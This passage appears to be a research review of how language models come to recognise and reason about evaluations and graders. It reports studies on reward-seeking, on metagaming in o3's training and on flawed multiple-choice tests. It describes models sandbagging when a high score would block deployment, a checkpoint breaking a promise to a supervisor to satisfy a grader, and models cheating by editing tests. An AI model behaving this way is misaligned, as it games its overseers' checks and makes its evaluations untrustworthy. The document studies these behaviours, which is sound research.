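The models' verdicts were also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. A neutral paraphrase of the oversight questions significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models. Adding a line saying the model was being tested lowered the AUROC of 21 of 35 models on the chat transcripts and raised it for the other 14. Instruction-tuned models had the largest losses.

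The model's activations may still contain the information when its answers are wrong. Rewriting the oversight questions reduced Gemma 2 9B Instruct's accuracy from 58% to as low as 34%, yet a probe trained on the original wording still separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of at least 0.98. A simpler probe, built from the difference between average activations, stayed near chance. The successful probe was trained on questions from the same benchmark, so it may have detected some other consistent difference between the two kinds.

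### Several measures that barely agree

Nayan and colleagues then tested whether a model responds differently when a request is framed as a test rather than as real. They used 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described the task as real or hypothetical. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1's answers. It refused outright in 16.5% of the real cases and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. It fully complied about as often in both, and most of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in ambiguous answers. Its reasoning contained signs of evaluation awareness in 1.7% of the real cases and 3.9% of the hypothetical ones.

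In a broader test, 35 models received 200 harmful requests from HarmBench in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Saying that the situation was real reduced this to 12.2%, and saying that a grader would assess the response reduced it to 13.2%. A model that behaves well only for graders should have complied less when told about the grader and more when told the situation was real. Compliance may have dropped in both cases because both statements make the request sound more serious. A hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B but barely changed the average across models.

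When a language model graded the responses, 21 of the 140 comparisons between a framing and the original showed a significant difference, but only one did when the researchers searched for keywords instead. Harmless requests given twice in identical form produced almost no difference, so random variation in the testing process is unlikely to explain the results.

Finally, Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across models, including sorting transcripts, sorting Devbunova's prompts, the probes, and sensitivity to rewording. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was significant. Models that were better at sorting transcripts tended to be less affected by how a harmful request was framed (a correlation of −0.79, or −0.77 after allowing for model size). Skill at sorting transcripts had almost no relationship with skill at sorting Devbunova's prompts (−0.18) or with the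 strength of the signal that probes found (−0.11).

This resembles Diamond and Evans's result for schoolchildren, whose skill with one cue predicted little about their skill with another, and it has the same weakness. With 32 to 36 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to be statistically significant, and noise in the measures would push the measured correlation below that even when the relationship is real. Still, anyone who claims that fine-tuning teaches evaluation awareness needs to specify which of these measures it improves. So far, the evidence is strongest for improvement in answering questions about transcripts.

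### Safety training and the habit of mentioning tests

Evidence from leading developers points to one kind of post-training in particular. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by the head of Apollo Research, uses OpenAI's o3 as its example. Apollo and OpenAI gave the model extra training against scheming, and some of this training at least doubled how often it mentioned being evaluated.

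Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a similar rise. In AISI's tests, an early version of the model mentioned being evaluated, without prompting, in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when AISI asked the models directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than the two earlier models.

Sonnet 4.5 seems to have acquired a stronger habit of mentioning tests without becoming better at recognizing them. This is what we would expect if it copied the habit from example answers. General growth in ability is a much harder way to explain the result, because it should also have improved the answers to the direct question.

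Anthropic also looked for the change in the model's activations. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. They compared a snapshot from early in post-training with the final model and ranked the features by how much more active they had become on each set of prompts.

Four features related to artificial or fictional situations were among the ten that grew most on one or more sets of safety tests:

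| Feature | What activates it |
|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | False statements and invented terms |
| Fictional content and entities | Fiction |
| Machine-generated text | Synthetic, boilerplate or nonsensical text |
| Rationalism and AI safety | Discussion of AI safety, and sites such as LessWrong |

The first of these features grew more than any other on staged scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, which Anthropic calls honeypots. In these scenarios, the researchers measured activations only while the model was reading the prompt, so the growth can't be a side effect of the model writing about tests in its answer. The features hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining.

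Anthropic's training had included scenarios very similar to these honeypots, so the model may have learned to recognize that kind of scenario. The features also grew on other safety tests, but for those tests the researchers averaged over prompts and answers together.

Anthropic interprets the results as an increase in salience. The model may already have been able to recognize evaluations near the start of post-training, and further training made it give that ability more weight. The feature for AI safety discussions fits this reading, since it responds to a kind of writing from the web that the model would have been trained on. The model may therefore have acquired the knowledge in pretraining and become more likely to use it after post-training.

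Anthropic says it doesn't fully understand what causes the behaviour, but expects that it is related to an expansion of its harmlessness training to cover conduct like that in the tests. It therefore didn't train its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling honeypots. Anthropic reports that an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but that the rate rose during training to about the same as Sonnet 4.5's.

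The early drop suggests that training on honeypots had contributed, and the later rise shows that something else can have the same effect. Anthropic hypothesizes that it had trained Opus 4.5 to think about why a user might be making a request. Testing is one possible reason for a provocative request, so the model may have learned to consider it and carried that habit into staged scenarios. The half-strength example describes this kind of spread. The habit has persisted, as Anthropic found significantly more verbalized evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models.

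None of this evidence isolates the effect of copying. The system cards attribute the increase to training on certain subjects, without saying how much of that training used example answers and how much used reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn also describes a result that counts against the simplest version of the copying view. Before training o3 with a method called deliberative alignment, Apollo and OpenAI removed the examples in which the model showed evaluation awareness, but the rate of evaluation awareness still rose. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written safety rules, first from selected examples and then through reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement learning could have caused the rise. The model might also have learned the habit from the remaining examples, in the way that Tang and Yen found, but nobody has tested this.

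### Where the first example came from

Copying can pass a habit from one model to the next, but it can't explain how the first model got it. If Olmo 3 learned to mention tests from DeepSeek-R1, then DeepSeek-R1 must have learned it from pretraining text, from another model's answers or from reinforcement learning. Exact copying would also keep the habit at the same rate in every generation, but the rate in Anthropic's models rose.

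Selection could account for the rise. Developers don't train on every answer a model writes, and for safety training they would normally keep the ones in which the model behaves well. Anthropic observes that models rarely do anything harmful after saying they are being evaluated, so answers with this remark should be kept more often.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers contain the remark, and that 95% of those pass the filter, compared with 60% of the rest. Of every 1,000 answers, 95 with the remark and 540 without it pass, so the remark appears in 15% of the examples used to train the next model. That model copies the rate in its own answers, and the same filter raises it to 22%. The developers never looked for the remark and might not have noticed it, but two rounds of filtering have more than doubled its frequency. The filter has acted as a reward, even though every step of the training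 consisted of copying examples.

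## The case that it comes from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning applies a similar filter thousands of times to the model's own attempts. On this third view, models learn to think about how their work will be checked because attempts that include this thinking pass slightly more often.

The argument is strong because every problem in RLVR has a grader, the program or model that scores the attempts. Asking what the grader will check could therefore earn reward in mathematics, code and games, whereas knowing chemistry helps only with chemistry problems. Wing found that practice helps people most on items built from specific rules, and asking what the grader will check is a rule that a model could reuse on every task.

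A model can have this habit without cheating. Coding problems often come with hidden tests, which run the model's code on inputs it hasn't seen. A model that reasons about which unusual inputs those tests will include may well write better code.

### A model with two habits

A small calculation shows how slight the advantage can be. Suppose that in each attempt a model either considers the grader, with probability p, or doesn't. Let d be the difference in average reward between the two kinds of attempt. One standard update multiplies the probability of each habit by exp(η × its average reward), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that one form of reinforcement learning, called natural policy gradient, reduces to this rule in a simple setting. The rescaling cancels out of the odds, p/(1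 − p), which leaves:

new odds = old odds × exp(ηd)

For the habit to grow from 2% to 20.6%, its odds must rise by a factor of 12.7, from 0.020 to 0.259. The sum of ηd over all steps must therefore be ln 12.7, or about 2.54. If η is 1 and the chance of passing rises from 60% to 62% when the model considers the grader, then d is 0.02 and this takes 127 steps. Another 127 steps would bring the habit to 77%. If d is zero, the habit stays at 2% however long the training lasts.

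This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. The speed in particular depends on the algorithm. GRPO, a popular algorithm for RLVR, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. In a simplified analysis of GRPO, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) found that the push on a habit's log-odds is also proportional to p(1 − p), which is only about 0.02 when p is 2%. With this extra factor and the same η and d, the rise to 20.6% would take about 20 times as long.

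The algorithm also reinforces everything in a successful attempt, so a useless remark could become more common if it tended to accompany something useful. A rise in remarks about graders therefore doesn't prove that the remarks helped.

Copying example answers moves a model only as far as the rate in the examples, but reinforcement learning can push it further. In the exams described earlier, the longest of four options is right 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. A model that has learned these frequencies from text, and picks its answers in proportion to them, will be right 28% of the time on questions it knows nothing about. If it always picked the longest option, it would be right 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning on such questions would therefore push the model from favouring the longest option, as it learned to do in pretraining, toward always picking it. In this way, reinforcement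 learning could make a model consistently use a cue it already knew.

Reinforcement learning needs pretraining or fine-tuning to supply the first instances of a habit, though. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a way of answering that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Real models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but training never rewards a habit too rare to appear in any attempt.

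### Choosing between ready-made behaviours

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which this selection is easy to see. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answers correctly when the prompt begins with "Distribution: A" and refuses when it begins with "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. Each answer starts with the character's name, and after fine-tuning the model picked each character about half the time.

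The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A prompts only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% with A prompts and fell from 40% to zero with B prompts. When the researchers trained it on B prompts instead, it came to answer mostly as Bob.

The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, but it selected a whole character, including how that character behaved on prompts not used in training. Similarly, a model that earned reward on coding problems by thinking about graders could carry that habit into a test set in a simulated office. But Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the two characters into the model, and they don't expect their example to closely resemble what happens in ordinary training.

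### What changed during o3's training

The best evidence from ordinary training comes from OpenAI's o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more capable. This stretch came before any safety training, so the training against scheming that Hobbhahn described can't explain what they found.

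They gave the checkpoints two kinds of test. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by tempting it to falsify a log. Capabilities tests check what it can do, here on hard engineering tasks. Over this stretch, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though OpenAI had not trained it on such scenarios. The share stayed at zero on capabilities tests, so the model was not making the remark everywhere.

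Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader behavior they call metagaming. In tabletop games, players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to decide what their characters do. A model metagames when it reasons about grading, reward or oversight that lies outside the task's story. It can do this without deciding whether it is in training, in an evaluation or in real use, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test.

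These results are consistent with each other if the model was learning to reason about graders in general. An engineering task has a grader but isn't a test of alignment. When the task is to fill in a log honestly under pressure, a model that reasons about what the grader is checking for is likely to conclude that it is honesty.

The model raised the possibility that it was being tested more often, but it did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it to sort transcripts. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

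The vocabulary of the reasoning changed too. Early in this stretch, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more, and more often to mean some source of oversight outside the story. People writing example answers would be unlikely to use the words that way, so this usage looks like a product of reinforcement learning. But across five of the alignment tests, the model also mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. The model presumably knew the name of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, from text, so reinforcement learning seems to have increased its use of an association it had already learned.

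Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw very little successful cheating in the training environments over this period, which complicates the idea that metagaming spread because it was rewarded. If thinking about the grader did earn extra reward, most of that reward must have come from honest means, such as anticipating hidden tests, or from undetected cheating.

### Longer reasoning and different incentives

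Reinforcement learning often makes models write longer reasoning, which gives them more chances to mention a grader. But if each page of reasoning had the same independent chance of mentioning one, a model would need to write about 11 times as much for length alone to explain the rise from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also checked the effect of length directly on the test about falsifying a log, where metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

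One experiment tested the effect of incentives with two versions of a set of questions. In the first, the prompt states that this is an evaluation and that a score above a certain threshold will block the model's deployment, which gives the model a reason to underperform. In the second, a score below the threshold blocks deployment, so it has no such reason. Evaluation awareness, by many different definitions, rose significantly during training in the first version but not in the second.

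The model seems to have learned to think about the evaluation when doing well had a drawback. A mere verbal tic should have become more common in both cases. The habit in the two-habit model is also less selective, since it would grow at the same rate on every task.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also rose in more recent runs at OpenAI, and Heidari and colleagues cite a rise in verbalized evaluation awareness during Olmo 3's RLVR stage. Models also reasoned more about the reward process when OpenAI gave them more capabilities training after safety training, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya have not studied that result in depth.

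### What later training did to the habit

Between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3, OpenAI gave the model further training, including safety training. The effect on metagaming varied greatly from test to test:

| Alignment test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1%, 58.3% | Not reported |
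| Questions with a reason to underperform | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| Recording unwelcome readings in a log | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't tell whether the apparent success in the last row means the model had begun to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its metagaming. A low rate in a released model therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning never taught it the habit.

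Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The samples came from different models, so the two rates aren't comparable.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Whether a model writes about its graders may not show whether it acts on what they reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their graders and observed how the models behaved. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

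They used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach the model the grader's preferences, because a capable model might treat a statement of them in the prompt as false or as part of a test. Unlike the documents about the § symbol, these describe only what various people and programs prefer, never what models do, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

Changing one belief was not enough. Suppose that a model reads that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts using them in place of longer loops. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy to believe the reverse. Their measure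 is the difference between the two:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one of the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. On three of four sets of coding tasks, however, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model already leaned toward the grader. Still, the error is a reason to trust changes in the gap from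 one checkpoint to the next more than its absolute size.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by RLVR on coding problems, where they learned to pass by editing the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research had separately formed the impression that the trained Kimi had a weaker tendency to cheat than the trained gpt-oss-120b.

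### Which side the o3 checkpoints took

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They used three choices of coding style (comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors) and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. EU law served as a control, since an invented regulation about loops should have little effect on how a model writes code. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions.

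Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whichever party the grader was paired with. The researchers put the probability of an increase between the first and last checkpoints at 1.000 for each of these three pairs. For the control pairs, which did not include the grader, the probabilities were 0.62, 0.98 and 0.84, so their gaps also changed somewhat, but much less. Results on individual sets of tasks were mixed, and the grader's advantage over users probably shrank in coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

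A second experiment used honesty in place of coding style. To get the access it needed for a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

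| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that graders reward finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour, perhaps because it already assumed this. Learning that they reward honesty changed its behaviour drastically. On the test about falsifying a log, the difference between the copies was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

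Later checkpoints might score higher for another reason, such as remembering the documents better. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked, but the later ones mentioned them more often while working. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly, and the grader gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of ten sets of tasks, so the check is weaker than its high probabilities (at least 0.997) suggest.

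Those probabilities also account only for chance variation in the responses. The researchers fine-tuned each copy once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other, far less than the 78-point difference. They could not repeat o3's reinforcement learning, so the finding is based on a single run.

### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI has not published o3's training data, so outsiders can't tell how many of the training prompts described how responses would be scored. If many did, the model may have learned to think about graders from instructions that told it to, rather than by discovering that this increased its reward.

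Defenders of the reinforcement learning view can point to Redwood Research's models, which became more sensitive to graders after a known kind of training, although that training let them gain much more from cheating than OpenAI observed in o3's training. Anthropic has something closer to a direct test of whether thinking about the grader increases reward. According to Højmark and colleagues, its system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training, and that pushing the model's activations away from its representation of the grader lowered its reward. This is what a positive d would look like in the two-habit model. But pushing on activations can also lower reward by making a model worse at its work in general.

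### Pursuing reward or expecting a graded task

People who accept these results still disagree about what they show about motive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya concede that they can't read the reason for a misaligned action directly from the model's written reasoning, which is long, circular and full of words with shifting meanings. Critics add that the category of metagaming is unclear, because a prompt doesn't mark where its story ends. Someone who sets a coding task may expect the model to think about how the work will be judged, so some of what counts as metagaming may be careful reading of the task.

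That is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour increased on the same tests during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe metagaming as a kind of reasoning that is useful for many purposes, and they don't claim that it is harmful in itself.

Another objection is that models learn reflexes, not goals. A model might learn to use certain phrases because a grader rewarded them, and keep using them after a user asks it to stop. A model trying to please anyone would adapt. The contrastive experiments answer this objection well, at least for coding. A fixed reflex would produce the same code whatever the model believed about the grader, but the late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when its beliefs changed.

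Some critics say that the model has learned to expect a certain kind of task, and this objection is harder to answer. After long training in which every prompt came with a grader, a model may treat similar prompts as graded and do what normally counts as success on them. It could do this without having a broader goal of getting reward. This would explain why metagaming is so rare in ordinary use, and why the same models can be helpful in conversations that have no score to maximize.

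One of the transcripts Højmark and colleagues publish could support either side. In it, the late checkpoint recalls that OpenAI's leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure, and considers whether its environment tests for this. It then reasons that the grader probably runs unit tests, which would fail if it kept the promise, so it must be in a different environment. It makes the promise and breaks it. The model's choice was plainly aimed at a good grade, but it depended on a guess about what kind of task it had been given.

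*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example with the same ambiguity. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answered 4. It may have preferred the reward to the user's request, or it may have taken the block as the better guide to the real task.

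Højmark and colleagues allow for this by treating reward-seeking as something a model does on certain kinds of prompt, not as a fixed trait. Their definition covers a model that values a good grade for its own sake and one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. All their evaluations of o3 involved either coding or scenarios much like those in the documents, so the results can't show whether the late checkpoint would side with the grader in a conversation that looks nothing like its training.

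The expectation account is a particularly good fit for the finding that o3 mentioned tests more often without getting better at sorting transcripts. A model that has become more inclined to see any prompt as graded will do the first but not necessarily the second.

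## The case that the tests give themselves away

On the fourth view, models' apparently special skill with tests comes mostly from careless writing and poor staging. A model is right to suspect that a staged office scenario is a test, just as a reader is right on many exams to suspect that the longest option is the answer. If so, people should benefit from the same flaws without being trained to exploit them, and the models' skill should disappear when someone fixes the test.

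### Faulty questions in human exams

Carter (1986), in *Test-Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, collected seventh-grade pupils' comments on a test written to illustrate faulty questions. The pupils were quite good at using clues in the questions to work out the answers. The teachers' comments suggested that teachers did not know they were providing such clues.

Adults can do the same in a subject they have not studied. Royal and Hedgpeth (2013), in *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates*, gave 63 medical school exam questions to 14 office staff at the school who had no training in medicine or science. After each question, the staff reported how they had chosen their answer. Their random guesses were right about 24% of the time. Guesses based on a cue were right nearly half the time, about as often as guesses based on partial knowledge. The staff classified their own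 guesses, so some guesses they attributed to cues may have drawn on knowledge.

Faults of this kind don't necessarily make a test worse at ranking people. McMorris, Brown and colleagues (1972), in *Effects of Violating Item Construction Principles*, wrote two forms of a social studies test and put a cue, a grammatical fault or a fault of length into half the questions on each. The faults made questions easier, but the test's reliability and its correlations with measures of achievement and intelligence hardly changed. Most students may have used the faults about equally well, since adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Or the faults may have been worth too few marks to affect the ranking.

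Later studies of real exams seem to contradict this. *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students* (Downing, 2005) examined 219 questions from four medical school exams and found that 100 broke at least one standard rule of question writing. On three of the four exams, the flawed questions were harder than the others, by up to 15 percentage points. Downing found this somewhat surprising, since medical students are presumably very test-wise.

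But most of the flaws were not cues. They were mainly negative questions ("Which of the following will NOT occur..."), options such as "all of the above", and vague questions, which test-wiseness is little help in answering.

Tarrant and Ware (2008), in *The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement*, found a more mixed effect in ten nursing exams in Hong Kong, where 47.3% of the questions were flawed. When they rescored the exams using only the unflawed questions, the pass rate fell from 94.3% to 90.6%, but the share of students scoring at least 80% rose from 14.5% to 20.9%. The flaws had apparently helped some weak students and held back some strong ones. But dropping nearly half the questions also makes scores depend more on luck, which spreads them out and could by itself produce more failures and more high marks.

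In *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design*, Moore argues that studies of flawed questions disagree because they count all flaws together, though some give the answer away and others confuse the reader. He used a program to look for 19 flaws in 1,230 questions from three sources. Flaws that confuse the reader increased the time people took by 14% to 29%. Flaws that give the answer away had no significant effect on time in questions from any of the three sources.

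One set came from the US medical licensing exam, which experts write under guidelines that warn against cues. Even so, 29.9% of the questions had a flaw that could cue the answer, most often a word that appeared in both the question and the right answer. These questions were not significantly easier than the others. The program may flag repeated words that help nobody, but the result is still evidence against the idea that competent readers exploit whatever cues they are given. A cue is unnecessary for people who already know the answer, and other people may not notice it.

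### Answering without the question

Cues are easier to study when test-takers can't see the material a question is about. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave undergraduates SAT reading questions without the passages, and the students still scored well above chance. According to Education Week (1994), 350 high school juniors also scored well above chance without the passages on a revised version of the test, though they scored lower than students who had read them.

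Katz and colleagues concluded that the questions largely measured something other than reading comprehension, and defended this view against critics in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. They had also found that students with higher verbal SAT scores were better at answering the questions without the passages, so whatever the students were using was related to the ability the test is supposed to measure. People and models may also be able to answer the same questions without the passage. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) used a model to pick out reading questions it could answer this way, and found that people could too.

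Researchers often give models a choices-only test, which shows the answer options but not the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this with four models, including Llama 2, on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter. Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style.

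To check whether the models had memorized the benchmarks, the researchers showed them the question with all four options blank, or with the right answer in all four places, so that only a memory of the correct letter could help. The models barely beat the baseline even in their best case. They usually did worse when judging each option separately than when shown all four together, which suggests that they were comparing the options.

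These models are now old, and they answered without reasoning first. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the choices-only test with 12 newer models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions on which guessing gives about 25%. Reasoning before answering improved choices-only scores in only 15 of 36 cases, and making one model reason for longer raised its score only slightly.

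The written reasoning gives some evidence of how the models did it. The researchers read 180 examples from three models on ARC, half of them ending in a right answer, and identified five strategies:

| Strategy | Example of what a model noticed or inferred |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | One option says that living things need energy, which is true whatever the question |
| Elimination | Rabbits don't eat mice, so an option saying they do must be wrong |
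| Finding patterns | Three of the four options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The missing question is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Shallow cues | 1.5 is the "messiest" number, so it is probably right |

Of the five strategies, only relying on shallow cues avoids the skills that a science question is meant to test. Reasoning that relied on these cues was also more likely to end in a wrong answer, while the other four strategies did not predict failure. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model chose its answer, but it did mention cues that the researchers had planted, such as duplicate options.

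Inferring the question was the most impressive strategy. On ARC, a model's guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time when it got the answer right, and 9% of the time when it got the answer wrong. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. A model that has worked out the question can then answer it in the normal way, so its success is little evidence that the test was carelessly written. A model could also recall a question from its training data. The researchers say they can't rule this out, though none of the guesses matched the original word for word.

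### What happens when someone repairs the test

In one ARC question, the options for demonstrating an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger changed "car engine" to "gas stove", the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

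This is what the flawed-test view predicts, although it is a single example. Repairing a whole benchmark is harder. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick right answers from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, it scored 41%, where chance is about 10%. GPT-4 Turbo had written the extra wrong options, which evidently made the right ones easier to pick out. The trained model also scored higher on GoldenSwag, a corrected version of HellaSwag, than on the original (93% against 87%).

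Tests of dangerous knowledge have this problem too. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge, without seeing the questions. If the models had guessed independently among four options, we would expect all three to be right on about 20. The researchers removed the 405 questions to better measure what a model knows.

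That may discard some good questions, because models can sometimes choose the right answer from the options alone even when the question isn't flawed. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counted a question as having a shortcut only if models could answer it from the options without correctly inferring the question. On TruthfulQA, this cut the share of questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The 6% figure depends on a model's judgment of whether the inferred and original questions mean the same thing, and the best judge agreed with people 82% of the time.

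They also applied a list of 19 writing rules, developed for human exams, to 12 benchmarks. Questions from real student exams broke fewer rules than those written by crowdworkers or models. Ten leading models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the rest. Poor writing therefore tended to lower scores, as it did for Downing's medical students.

Shortcuts made much less difference when the models could see the whole question. The models averaged 77% both on questions with a shortcut and on questions without one, and removing the questions with shortcuts didn't change the ranking of the ten models. Questions with shortcuts may be harder in other ways, which could hide some benefit. But a model that can answer from a cue alone doesn't necessarily rely on it when it has the question too.

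### A cue that people don't seem to use

Human and machine test-takers may not have the same cues. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) asked whether right answers are mentioned more often than wrong ones. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a reader who knows nothing else might pick Paris because it is the most familiar.

For each question, they searched Wikipedia for the five passages closest in meaning to all the options together, leaving out the question itself. They then matched each passage to the option it most resembled. An option that matched three of the five had a prevalence of 60%. Always picking the most prevalent option beat guessing on all four sets of questions:

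| Questions | Chance | Picking the most prevalent option |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology, three options | 33.3% | 34.2% |
| Biopsychology, four options | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Immunopharmacology | 25.0% | 27.4% |
| School science (SciQ) | 25.0% | 34.0% |

The first and third gains are small enough to be due to chance. The largest gain is for SciQ, where crowdworkers wrote the wrong options, sometimes with help from a program. Right answers were also more common than wrong ones in textbooks, but not consistently in a broader collection that included news articles and forum threads.

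People don't seem to benefit from this cue. Zotos and colleagues showed 106 people sets of options and asked which term the most people would recognize. The participants did not generally favor the right answers, and if anything they tended to pick terms less prevalent in Wikipedia. Writers may leave out what everyone knows. For example, the researchers cite a finding that "green banana" is far more common in books than "yellow banana". The university students who had taken the biopsychology and immunopharmacology exams also didn't find questions easier when the right answer was more prevalent.

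Language models learn from how often words appear in text, so they could plausibly use a cue that people miss. Zotos and colleagues didn't test whether models do this. If models do, the flaw is in the test, but the ability to exploit it comes from training on text, and a competent reader wouldn't necessarily have it.

### Does a probe detect a test or a format?

Much of the evidence that models recognize evaluations may have a similar problem. A probe that separates benchmark questions from ordinary conversations may detect only the standard layout of benchmarks.

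Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this with a set of prompts that Nayan and colleagues later borrowed. The set includes both benchmark-style and casual prompts for each of two purposes, evaluation and ordinary use. She took the benchmark-style evaluation prompts from benchmarks such as MMLU, and the casual ordinary prompts from messages people had sent to ChatGPT. She then had a model rewrite some of those messages as benchmark questions, with lettered options or as structured word problems, without mentioning evaluation. For casual evaluation prompts, she used the opening lines of conversations in a dialogue benchmark.

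She trained one set of probes in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual user messages of similar length. She trained a second set on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted purpose. The table shows how often probes at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct labelled each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
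| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
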